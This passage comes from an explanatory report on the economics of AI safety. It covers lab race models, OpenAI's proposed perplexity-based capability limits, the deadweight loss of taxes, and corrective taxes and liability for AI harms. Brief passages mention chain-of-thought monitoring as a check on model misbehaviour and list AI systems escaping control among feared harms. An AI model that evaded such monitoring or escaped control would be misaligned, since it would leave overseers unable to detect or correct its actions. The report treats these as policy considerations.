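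Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If the risk stays at a constant 0.9 and safety knowledge advances at 60 rather than 50 percent of top speed, the upper limit in the table falls from 1 to 0.8, and permanent racing stops being stable. Safety research funded by one lab would then also change what its rivals find profitable. But safety knowledge advances by itself in this model, so firms can't choose to spend more on it, and the model doesn't show who would pay.

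### Does the winner have to take everything?

Much of the pressure in race models comes from the assumption that only the winner gets the prize. Suppose the two labs in the earlier example always split the $100 billion equally. If only one lab spent more on safety, it would gain $0.5 billion instead of losing $0.7 billion. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 is 20 percent safe when losing the race is as bad as disaster, 40 percent safe when losing is half as bad, and fully safe when it is a fifth as bad.

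Jensen and colleagues show that a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the lab's competitors can no longer keep up and it can spend freely on safety. They note that this holds only if the prize for winning is fixed, which is an even stricter assumption. If the lab values better AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, it will keep spending on performance even after its competitors have fallen behind.

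Firms can race even when there is no single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout and can still end up in a race that makes them both worse off. It is enough that each firm loses money when the other improves. If neither firm lost money this way, the middle range in the table would disappear. A firm without rivals would still spend less on safety than is best for society, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than its owners.

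*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest between the United States and China is not really a race and isn't worth running. If they are right that there is no finish line, models that assume a single prize exaggerate the pressure to cut corners, though commercial rivalry between American labs would remain.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on capability levels that none will cross until they can monitor AI well enough. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he had already called for voluntary slowdowns in September. But Willison (2026) also quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, though this must not excuse recklessness.

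Pachocki wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of the scores OpenAI published for its models on its own code. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, one can convert them into the probability that a model assigns, on average, to the correct token.

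| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The last row is a forecast, not the limit itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. His example of what developers would have to achieve before crossing a limit was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify how to measure such a milestone or who would verify it. Altman endorsed the idea,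 but no other developer had publicly agreed to it when these reports were published.

A single limit on log-perplexity per token would be hard to apply to several labs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1.5 per word. A model that uses 1.5 tokens per word would score 1.0 per token, while one that uses two would score 0.75 and seem much closer to the limit. Labs could avoid this by measuring log-perplexity per character on the same test text.

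A bigger difficulty is that labs can improve a model without changing its perplexity. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning does this. A lab that reached the limit could move compute from pretraining to later stages of training and keep advancing. This is probably why he wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

A limit of this kind would affect labs very differently from a delay of equal length for everyone. It doesn't affect a lab until the lab reaches it. The leader then has to stop while the others catch up, so it may lose its whole lead, while a lab far behind loses nothing for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader accepts the same terms only when it expects the others to stop too.

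### A common rule and China

Amodei rejects a full halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and the industry to set the pace together. A single American lab can delay the frontier only by its lead over the next one. Coordination can extend that delay, because if all American labs slow down equally, it can last as long as their joint lead over everyone else.

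In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs keep their pace, an American law could cause a delay no longer than that lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day waiting period adds about four months, which is within the limit. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September would probably exceed it unless China also slowed down.

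A law would also shrink the lead that Amodei wants to keep. A four-month delay would cut a six-month lead to two months, though Chinese labs that learn from American models would also slow by an unknown amount. He therefore proposes both safety talks with China and continued limits on advanced chip exports to keep Chinese labs from closing the gap.

### Checking that rivals have slowed

Labs will keep to a common pace only if they can tell when another lab breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. In the earlier example with a constant risk of 0.9, a firm that keeps to the agreed pace is worth 0.40. By their formula, a firm that cheats is worth 0.345 if its rival finds out at once and up to 0.417 if the rival never does. The agreement therefore holds only if the rival discovers cheating soon enough.

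Restricting a model's release affects rivals as well as customers. When a lab withholds a powerful model from the public but uses it internally, its rivals don't know what it has. They may suspect that it is racing and speed up. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could reduce this suspicion if rivals trust their reports.

Race models differ on whether openness helps. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because teams that know they are close take more risks. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Emery-Xu and others in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms benefit from openness because they can punish a cheat by racing, which is impossible when teams choose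 only once. Labs that watch one another for years seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Pachocki also favored openness when he released OpenAI's scores, although he admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

A promise can also be too conditional to matter. Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did too, and Tech Trenches dismissed that pledge, arguing that at least one rival never would. The six-week delay doesn't depend on rivals slowing down.

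### Protection for incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh say that Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz share Brivael Le Pogam's worry that government limits could mainly protect established firms. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam adds that Amodei proposes ways to keep AI under control but no way to control the officials who could shut it down.

The models lend this worry some support, because they can be used to justify the outcome that the critics fear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers between firms can sometimes make society better off by weakening the race. Their model covers speed and the risk of catastrophe, while the critics are concerned about high prices, political influence and the loss of new ideas. A government could accept the argument about risk and still decide that having a few dominant labs would do too much harm.

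An agreement among only the leading labs would also leave them exposed to newcomers. If the five largest labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, other organizations control enough chips to train very large models. Those organizations use most of their chips for other purposes and would need time and skilled staff to switch, but a capability limit on the leaders would give them time. Unless the limit covered newcomers too, the frontier would advance again once one of them passed the level where the leaders had stopped.

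## How taxes lower output, and by how much

The claim that safety spending lowers output the way a tax does depends on how taxes affect output. Economists have a standard explanation for the loss taxes cause and some good measurements, but most of these are of something other than that loss.

### The tax wedge

Suppose a homeowner would pay up to $50 to have her hedge cut, and a gardener would do it for $45 or more. If they agree on a price, they gain $5 between them. If the government taxes each job $10, she would have to pay at least $55 for him to keep $45, so the job doesn't happen. They lose the $5, and the government collects nothing. Economists call the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller gets the tax wedge. It stops every trade whose gain is smaller than the tax.

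A neighbour who would pay $70 still hires the gardener. The tax leaves the two of them $10 worse off, but the government can spend that $10. The revenue is therefore a transfer rather than a loss to society, and the deadweight loss is the $5 that nobody gets.

People also use up resources to avoid taxes. A writer at Econlib describes paying about $20 for a taxi to a car rental office in downtown Winnipeg because renting at the airport would add close to $200 in taxes. The government gets none of the $200, and the deadweight loss is the $20 and the extra 15 minutes.

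A teaching example in Kent State University's *Tax Rates and DWL* calculates the loss across a whole market. Buyers want 300,000 units of a good when it is free, and 30,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price. The good costs nothing to supply, so its price equals the tax. The first two taxes in the table are from the example, and the other two extend it.

| Tax per unit | Units bought | Buyers' gain | Revenue | Deadweight loss |
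|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | 270,000 | $1,215,000 | $270,000 | $15,000 |
| $2 | 240,000 | $960,000 | $480,000 | $60,000 |
| $5 | 150,000 | $375,000 | $750,000 | $375,000 |
| $6 | 120,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 | $540,000 |

A $1 tax makes buyers $285,000 worse off. Of that, $270,000 becomes tax revenue and the other $15,000 benefits no one. Doubling the tax quadruples that $15,000 loss. Above $5, raising the tax further reduces revenue.

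### The deadweight-loss formula

The loss is half the tax multiplied by the number of trades it stops, because the stopped trades were worth anything from nothing to the full amount of the tax. Econlib's *Deadweight Loss from Taxes Is Proportional to the Square of the Tax* turns this into a general formula with a few lines of algebra:

$$\text{deadweight loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e\, t^{2} B$$

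Here *t* is the tax as a fraction of the price, *B* is the tax base (what people spent on the good before the tax), and *e* is the elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity falls when the price rises by one percent. The rate is squared because a higher tax stops more trades, and the additional trades are more valuable than those a lower tax would stop. The formula assumes that sellers will supply any amount at a constant price.

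With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives these results, all as percentages of the base.

| Tax rate | Fall in quantity | Revenue | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 40% | 20% | 32% | 4% |

The 20 percent tax destroys less than 6 cents of value for each dollar it raises. Raising the tax from 20 to 40 percent brings in another 14 percent of the base and destroys another 3 percent, or 21 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

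This is why economists usually prefer low tax rates on a broad base. If people spend $100 billion on a range of goods, a 20 percent tax on all of them raises $18 billion and causes a deadweight loss of $1 billion. A 40 percent tax on half of them raises only $16 billion and causes a deadweight loss of $2 billion.

The 20 percent tax cuts output by a tenth, but the deadweight loss is only a hundredth of the base. The loss is smaller because the labour and materials that would have made the missing tenth can be used elsewhere, and people who work less have more free time. The formula measures only how much more the missing output would have been worth to buyers than it cost to produce.

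The formula can also understate the loss, because it covers only the market with the new tax. Goulder and Williams show that it typically does so by a substantial amount. A fuller formula also includes taxes already in place in other markets and the changes in quantity that the new tax causes there. For example, a sales tax reduces what a wage will buy, so some people work a little less. If their earnings drop by $1 billion and income tax already takes 30 percent, that adds about $300 million to the loss. Economists often use the simple formula anyway, since they rarely know how a tax affects every other market.

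### Taxes on things in fixed supply

When sellers also respond to the price, the loss depends on both sides of the market. The *e* in the formula becomes

$$e = \frac{e_d\, e_s}{e_d + e_s}$$

where *e*<sub>d</sub> is the elasticity of demand and *e*<sub>s</sub> is the elasticity of supply. If sellers supply the same amount at any price, *e*<sub>s</sub> is zero and so is the loss, however strongly buyers respond.

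Land is the usual example. Suppose a bare plot rents for $10,000 a year and the government takes 40 percent of the rent. The owner can't move the plot or make it disappear, and tenants will still pay $10,000 for it. The owner keeps $6,000, the government gets $4,000, and the plot stays in use. The tax also lowers the plot's sale price. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a plot that earns $10,000 a year forever is worth $200,000, and one that earns $6,000 is worth $120,000. Because later buyers pay less for the land, the person who owns it when the government announces the tax bears nearly all of the tax.

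In practice the loss is small but not zero. The supply of drainage and buildings is not fixed, so a tax that falls on them as well as the land leads people to build less. Assessors have to estimate what a plot would be worth without its buildings, and they will sometimes get this wrong.

### Why inputs should normally go untaxed

A tax on an input to production causes a further loss because firms change how they make things. Suppose a company can make equally good chairs from $50 of steel or $55 of wood. A 20 percent tax on steel raises the cost of the steel to $60, so the company switches to wood. Each chair now uses $5 more of society's resources, and the government gets no revenue. A tax on the finished chair would lead some buyers not to buy, but the company would still use steel, the cheaper material.

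Diamond and Mirrlees gave a general version of this argument in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). They considered a government that can't charge each person a fixed sum suited to their circumstances, so it has to tax what people buy and sell, which distorts their choices. They showed that such a government normally does no better by distorting production as well.

The argument works by contradiction. Suppose the government has chosen the best possible taxes, but firms produce wastefully, so the economy could make more from the same resources. The government could then give everyone a slightly larger cash grant. People would want to buy a little more, and the economy could meet that demand by producing less wastefully. Everyone would be better off, so the original taxes were not the best possible. Since taxes on sales between firms cause this kind of waste, the best system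 would not include them. A value-added tax follows the same principle by refunding the tax firms pay on their inputs.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The government can tax every kind of sale to consumers at whatever rate it likes.
- Firms take prices as given.
- Firms earn no pure profits, or the government takes any they earn.
- Production does not directly harm or benefit outsiders.

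Profits matter because without them a tax on inputs must raise the price of final goods, which the government could have done directly. If firms earn profits that the government can't tax directly, an input tax may tax them indirectly. The first condition can also fail. Diamond and Mirrlees give the example of subsistence farmers, whose sales to consumers are hard to tax but whose dealings with firms are not. They suggest treating these farmers as consumers, which allows taxes on what firms sell to them. The last condition fails when, for instance, firms burn a polluting fuel, which can justify a corrective tax on the fuel.

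### Okun's leaky bucket

Governments raise much of their revenue to transfer it to other people. Okun's *Equality and Efficiency* (1975) compared this to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept before they wanted the transfers to stop.

Okun's example used American incomes from 1974, when the poorest fifth of families averaged about $5,000 after tax, according to the passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*. Suppose each family in the richest 5 percent pays an extra $4,000 to be transferred to the poorest fifth. There are four poor families for each rich one, so each poor family would get $1,000 if nothing leaked from the bucket. If a fifth leaks out, each gets $800.

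The leak includes the cost of running the programme and the value lost when rich families work or invest less. Poor families may also work less if their payments shrink as they earn more. The money that reaches poor families is not part of the leak, because it has only changed hands. The size of the leak is a factual question, but how much a country should accept depends on how much more $800 means to a family living on $5,000 than the tax means to a rich one.

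Recipients can also use the money in ways that add to output. *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides, 2014), an International Monetary Fund staff paper, mentions cash payments that encourage poor families to send their children to school. If those children earn more as adults, the country recovers some of the output lost to the tax.

### Tax changes and output in the United States

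Simply comparing taxes with output gives a misleading estimate of how taxes affect output. Governments often cut taxes when they expect a recession, and output may then fall despite the cut. They also raise taxes to pay for wars, when military spending pushes output up. Both practices make taxes look less harmful to output than they are.

Romer and Romer (2010), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Changes*, avoided this problem by identifying the reason for each tax change. They read presidential speeches, economic reports and congressional documents for every significant federal tax change from 1945 to 2007. They excluded changes that responded to economic conditions, such as the 1975 cut meant to fight a recession, and changes that accompanied new spending. This left 54 quarterly changes meant to reduce an inherited deficit or serve a long-run goal such as faster growth. The table shows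 the largest effect they estimated for a tax increase worth 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP).

| Tax changes included | Largest effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Changes in revenue, adjusted for the business cycle | −1.2% |
| All tax laws | −1.9% |
| Only the 54 selected changes | −2.9% |
| Selected changes with long-run goals | −3.0% |
| Selected changes to reduce a deficit | +2.5%, but not distinguishable from zero |
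| Selected changes, 1950–1980 | −4.3% |
| Selected changes, 1981–2007 | −3.1% |

Across all 54 tax changes, output was lowest ten quarters after a tax increase. The result held when Romer and Romer accounted for government spending, oil prices and monetary policy, although leaving out the large 1948 tax cut reduced the estimated fall in output to 2.2 percent. Investment fell especially sharply. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

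These are large effects, but they don't measure deadweight loss. By the simple formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, raising a tax on all national income from 30 to 31 percent would add about 0.15 percent of income to deadweight loss, a twentieth of the fall in GDP that Romer and Romer found. GDP falls by more partly because it leaves out the free time people gain when they work less. Households also have less to spend after a tax increase, which can leave workers and factories idle until the economy adjusts. The fall in GDP shrinks from 2.9 percent after ten quarters to 1.8 percent after fifteen, but it stays near that level for the rest of the five years they tracked, so it isn't only a brief slump.

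*The Dynamic Effects of Personal and Corporate Income Tax Changes* (Mertens and Ravn, 2013) also uses the recorded reasons for tax changes, but separates personal from corporate income taxes. It too finds large short-run effects on output, and that the effects depend on the type of tax.

### Taxes and invention

A tax does more lasting damage if it reduces invention, because later work builds on earlier discoveries. *Taxation and Innovation* (Akcigit and Stantcheva, 2022), a research review, cites evidence that the American states with the most innovation grew fastest between 1900 and 2000. This is a correlation, and growth may also attract inventors.

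*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2022) links records of everyone in the United States who had patented an invention since 1920 to each state's personal and corporate income taxes. Because state taxes differ and change at different times, researchers can compare inventors who faced different rates in the same year.

Akcigit and colleagues found that higher taxes reduced the number of inventions and changed where people made them, but did not lower their average quality. Personal income taxes affected the overall amount of invention and led inventors to move. Corporate taxes mainly affected inventors who worked for companies. The effect on whole states was large, and it matched the combined effect of some inventors producing less and others leaving.

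Suppose a state raises its taxes and loses ten patents a year, four because inventors invent less and six because they move to a neighboring state. The country loses only the first four. The effect on a single state therefore overstates what would happen if every state raised its taxes together, though some inventors might then go abroad.

Much of an invention's value goes to people other than the inventor. If a tax prevents an invention, the people who would have used it or improved on it lose out, as well as the person who would have owned the patent. The simple formula counts only the gains of buyers and sellers, so it understates the loss from a tax that discourages invention.

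### Redistribution and growth across countries

Ostry and colleagues asked whether countries that redistribute more grow more slowly. They used Gini coefficients for 153 countries from 1960 to 2010. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has it all. They measured redistribution as the difference between a country's coefficient before and after taxes and cash payments, and compared it with growth over the following five years, adjusting for the country's starting income and its inequality after redistribution.

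Ostry and colleagues found that redistribution had a tiny positive effect on growth that was not statistically significant, while higher inequality after taxes went with slower growth. They conclude that redistribution has, on average, helped growth by lowering inequality. They found possible harm only in extreme cases, where very large redistribution may shorten a country's periods of strong growth, which would roughly cancel the benefit of lower inequality.

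The evidence on redistribution is weaker than the evidence on American tax changes. The data are scarce and unreliable, and Ostry and colleagues admit they may not contain enough information to reveal a negative effect. The household surveys behind the data generally leave out sales taxes and public services such as schooling. Countries also differ in many ways that the comparison can't allow for, and a government may find it easier to redistribute when it expects growth.

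Even so, the findings do not contradict those of Romer and Romer. A tax increase that lowers output by 3 percent and then does no more damage reduces growth by an average of only 0.6 percentage points a year over five years, and does not affect growth afterward. An effect that small would be hard to detect by comparing countries. Romer and Romer also excluded tax increases that paid for new spending, so they estimated the effect of taxation alone, while Ostry and colleagues measured the combined effect of taxing and redistributing the money.

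### What the revenue has to be worth

The cost of a dollar of tax depends on the rate, the base and how people respond, so no study gives a single figure for it. But the formula shows how much the spending must be worth to make up for the loss. The table assumes that the government increases an existing tax and has no others.

| Change in the tax | Elasticity | Value that each extra dollar of revenue must produce |
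|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 0.5 | $1.06 |
| 20 to 40% | 0.5 | $1.21 |
| 40 to 50% | 0.5 | $1.41 |
| 20 to 40% | 0.25 | $1.09 |
| 20 to 40%, on land alone | 0 | $1.00 |

A school programme that produces $1.30 of benefits per dollar would justify raising the tax from 20 to 40 percent, but not from 40 to 50 percent. If the government wasted the money, the country would be poorer by the full amount spent, even if the money came from a tax on land.

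## Where the comparison with taxation holds and where it fails

Under a tax, people stop making trades that were barely worthwhile, and the government collects money on the rest. When a lab moves chips from capability research to safety, nobody pays a higher price and no government collects anything, but capability research still has fewer chips. How much this difference matters depends on who orders the move, how long it lasts and what the safety work achieves.

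### Where safety spending acts like a tax

Taxation and safety spending both draw on scarce resources. A government that hires 1,000 engineers leaves 1,000 fewer for private firms, just as a lab that runs safety experiments on 1,000 chips leaves 1,000 fewer for its other work.

Losses also rise faster than the amount diverted, though not in the same pattern as under a tax. The table applies Gan's square-root rule to a lab with 50 units of compute in capability research.

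| Units moved out of research | Fall in the pace of research | Part in proportion to the units moved | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 22.5% | 20% | 2.5% |

The loss beyond the proportional part roughly quadruples when the diversion doubles, much as deadweight loss does when a tax rate doubles. But for small diversions, the proportional part is nearly all of the loss. Society loses the full value of the research given up, whereas a small tax causes almost no loss beyond the money it moves. The safety work therefore has to be worth at least as much as the research it displaces.

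A lasting mandate comes closest to a real tax. Suppose a law reserves 10 percent of all compute, including future purchases, for safety work that earns a lab nothing. A data centre that costs $10 billion and would have earned $10.8 billion over its life would now earn $9.7 billion, so the lab doesn't build it. Society loses the $0.8 billion surplus, which is a deadweight loss in the strict sense, and gets no safety research from the data centre either.

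However, such a law doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of chips. A lab that can use only 90 percent of what it buys pays 11 percent more for each chip it can use as it likes. Whether it buys fewer chips in total depends on how sensitive its demand is to that price.

| Elasticity of the lab's demand for compute | Compute left for research and customers | Total compute bought |
|---|---|---|
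| 0.5 | −5% | +5% |
| 1 | −10% | unchanged |
| 2 | −19% | −10% |

If a lab's demand for compute is insensitive to price, the lab buys extra chips to replace some of those it must reserve for safety. It always ends up with less compute for research and customers, but it builds fewer data centres only if the price elasticity of its demand is above 1. Nobody seems to have measured that elasticity for frontier labs, and Gan takes the growth of compute as given.

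Under the literal wording of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, buying another chip didn't increase what the company owed. If Sam Altman's later version covered future purchases, OpenAI would also owe a fifth of every new chip, so only that version could discourage new data centres.

### No price gap, and no fewer chips at first

A tax causes deadweight loss through the tax wedge, the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. A lab that reassigns its own chips to safety work creates no such gap. It loses the other work those chips would have done, and adding a deadweight loss would count that work twice.

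One could reply that a rule forcing a lab to reassign chips works like a hidden tax. Suppose the last unit of compute is worth $10 million to a lab whether used for research or safety, and a regulator makes the lab move five more units from research to safety. As the units move, the value to the lab of the last unit rises steadily to $11 million in research and falls steadily to $4 million in safety. The lab gives up research worth $52.5 million for safety work it values at $35 million, a net loss of $17.5 million. On a graph, this loss is the same triangle economists draw for the deadweight loss from a tax.

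The reply is correct about shifts a lab is forced to make. But the $17.5 million is the value of the forgone research minus what the lab gets in return, so it isn't an additional cost. The figure also leaves out what the safety work is worth to everyone else, and if that exceeds $17.5 million, society gains from the rule. When a lab shifts compute by choice, it presumably expects no net loss, although it may be responding to outside pressure.

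The comparison is also weak in the short run because labs order their chips far ahead, so a training delay this winter can't reduce the number of chips Anthropic has this winter. In this respect, installed compute resembles land. But a taxed plot usually stays in the same use, while diverted chips are taken away from the work they were doing. The fixed supply rules out the loss from chips never being built, but not the loss of that work.

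This protection lasts only until the lab next orders compute, because labs that expect to divert compute every year will plan for it. So over several years, the unbuilt data centre is a better guide to the cost than the plot of land.

### A product instead of a transfer

Tax revenue is a transfer rather than a loss, and prices can work the same way. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that charges the most users will pay. This moves money from users to the developer without changing the total, because users still buy the system.

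Safety work uses up chip time, electricity and people's working hours, so comparing it with redistribution understates its cost. The comparison also leaves out the benefit of safety work. The table uses invented benefits and assumes that a transfer loses a fifth of the money on the way.

| Use of $100 million | Value received by somebody | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer with a 20 percent leak | $80 million | −$20 million |
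| Safety work that prevents $150 million of expected harm | $150 million | +$50 million |
| Safety work that achieves nothing | $0 | −$100 million |

Safety work can be better or worse than any transfer, depending on what it produces. In Gan's model, it produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous at every later date, so the same work protects more if a lab does it early. The danger in the model comes partly from each month spent at a given level of capability and partly from each gain in capability, so a pause in which nobody learned anything about safety would add months of danger without making the later gains any safer.

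Outsiders can't easily inspect what safety spending produces. Residents can see whether their taxes paid for a school, but nobody can observe a disaster that safety research prevented, so it is easier to show that safety spending could be worthwhile than that a particular programme was.

### Risks that fall on other people

The usual analysis of taxes assumes that the market works well without them, which is false when production harms outsiders. Say a factory earns $10 on each unit it makes but causes $15 of harm to its neighbours. A tax of $15 a unit stops production and leaves society $5 better off per unit, though someone who ignored the neighbours would record a loss of $10. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

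AI developers may face the same problem on a larger scale. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, each person who uses an AI system can harm everyone else a little, for example by making fraud or false information more common. Suppose there are 1,000 households, and each new user gains $10 but causes every household an expected harm of 2 cents. A developer that bears only one household's share of the harm weighs 2 cents against $10 and makes the sale. The total harm is about $20, so society loses about $10 on each sale.

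Firms may also have an incentive to use AI that nobody has checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. Firms that let unverified agents do the work keep the gains, while everyone shares the risk. In their theoretical model, measured output can rise while its real value to people falls. If so, some of the output that a safety rule prevents is worth less than its price suggests.

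#### Trading output for a lower risk of disaster

Suppose safety measures reduce output by 2 percent and cut the chance of losing everything from 10 to 7 percent. Both figures are invented. With output normally equal to 1, expected output changes from

$$0.90 \times 1 = 0.90 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.93 \times 0.98 = 0.911$$

Output is 2 percent lower if all goes well, but expected output is 1.3 percent higher. In general, a safety measure raises expected output if

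$$c < \frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_1}$$

where *c* is the fraction of output it costs, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of disaster without and with the measure.

| Chance of disaster, before and after | What the disaster destroys | Largest loss of output worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 7% | everything | 3.2% |
| 10% to 9% | everything | 1.1% |
| 1% to 0.7% | everything | 0.3% |
| 10% to 7% | a tenth of output | 0.3% |

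Cutting the risk by 30 percent is worth far less if the risk is already small or the disaster would be only partial. In either case, the 2 percent loss would be too much. Two people who agree about how large a loss a safety measure would cause can therefore disagree about whether to take it.

The rule assumes that only average output matters. People who dislike gambling with everything they have would accept a larger loss. The rule also assumes that the safety measure causes the fall in risk, that rivals don't undo it, and that slower AI doesn't increase other dangers, such as diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

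How long the loss lasts matters most, because the rule compares a permanent loss of output with a permanent disaster, while a delay usually reduces output only temporarily. If people value future output 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, and output doesn't grow, all future output is worth about 33 years of current output. Losing 2 percent of output for one year then reduces the total by 0.06 percent. Lowering the risk by about a twentieth of a percentage point would make up for that.

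None of this proves that labs need a rule, because a lab that would lose everything in the disaster, and only 2 percent of its profits by being careful, would make the same trade on its own. Labs need outside pressure when being careful costs them more than it costs society, or when they bear less than their share of the harm. If being careful drives customers to rivals and cuts a lab's profits by 10 percent, the lab can expect 84 percent of its normal profits (0.93 × 0.90), compared with 90 percent if it does nothing, so it will refuse a trade that would benefit society. A lab also bears less than its share when the harm exceeds what it owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest.

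### Why a charge for harm may fall short

Guerreiro and colleagues examine why charging AI developers for the harm they cause might not work when developers and regulators disagree about that harm.

In the model, a developer can release a system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited group of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it exposes more people to the harm. After the test, the developer releases the system widely or withdraws it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

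If everyone agreed on how much harm to expect, the government could bill the developer for any harm that occurred, but this fails when expectations differ. Suppose a system is worth $100 million in sales, and the regulator expects it to do $150 million of harm while the developer expects $50 million. The developer releases it because it expects to pay only $50 million, but the regulator expects society to suffer a net loss of $50 million. Billing can also fail when everyone agrees, if a developer's liability can't exceed its sales revenue.

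The government could instead charge $150 million in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop the release in this example, but it wouldn't lead to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the test to show that its system is safe, so it values the test more than the regulator does and includes too many people in it. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more than pessimistic ones, so developers would pretend to be pessimistic.

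Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of test users, then approving or withdrawing the system based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it sets the limit itself. They compare their proposal with Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos, though Anthropic adopted that restriction voluntarily.

The result is less damaging to the case for taxes than it first seems, because it applies to a tax charged at a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can match their rule if it takes all of the developer's revenue whenever the developer serves more or fewer users than is best, although such a tax is effectively a prohibition. They also evaluate every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the proposed approval process will block systems that would have done more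 good than harm.

In the model, harm comes only from people using a system after release, so it is useful for thinking about restricted access but less so for compute shares or dangers that arise during training. The 2026 version of the paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

### Steering research with taxes and liability

Another model, by the economist Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who wrote the model of a single lab), is more favourable to taxes. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, published in a journal in 2025) considers a fixed number of scientists who choose between two competing technologies. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and society learns whether it is only by using it.

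Without a tax, scientists ignore the harm when they choose what to work on. Gans shows that a tax equal to the expected harm can correct both how people use the technologies and how scientists divide their time, under a particular assumption about how research effort produces advances. In this model, the tax makes the more harmful technology less profitable, so some scientists move to the other one rather than stop doing research. A charge on dangerous capability research might similarly lead a lab to do more research on safer methods rather than less research overall.

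Guerreiro and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Gans about taxes to differences in belief about the chance of harm. Everyone in Gans's model agrees on that chance, which is hard to accept as an assumption because people who have worked in AI for decades disagree about it by orders of magnitude.

Gans also compares policies under more realistic limits. Governments can tax a technology only after they know it is harmful, and firms can't pay more in damages than they gained from using it. He finds that liability for actual harm does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. A research ban does worst because people can keep using the existing harmful version, but nobody can improve it.

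His most surprising result is that society may want to put more research into a harmful technology. A technology that brings each user $10 of benefit and causes $15 of harm destroys $5 of value when used, but another advance that raises the benefit to $20 without changing the harm would make its use create $5 of value. Research on this technology could then be worth more than research on a safer but less developed one. Applied to AI, this would be an argument for speeding up.

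But the argument depends on the harm staying the same as the technology improves. If the advance also doubled the harm to $30, the loss would grow from $5 to $10. Many of the most feared harms from AI grow with capability, such as help with weapons or systems that escape control. Gans acknowledges that his conclusions change for such harms, and that very large harm strengthens the case for bans. His ranking of policies is therefore more relevant to fraud or biased decisions than to existential catastrophe.

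### One lab is not a tax authority

A lab's own promise applies only to that lab, unlike a national tax, which applies to every firm in the country, so rivals can undo some of its effects. This leakage reduces both the world's loss of progress and the gain in safety. If rivals undo half of both effects in the earlier example, output falls by 1 percent and the chance of disaster falls to 8.5 percent, so expected output rises to 0.906 instead of 0.911. If those rivals are less careful than the lab that slowed down, the risk might not fall at all.

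Taxes also have limited reach, since companies can build data centres abroad. The difference is therefore one of degree, and a law covering every American lab would be much more like a national tax than Anthropic's six-week delay is. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse only one country but consider international cooperation essential when AI causes harm across borders.

### What society loses when research slows

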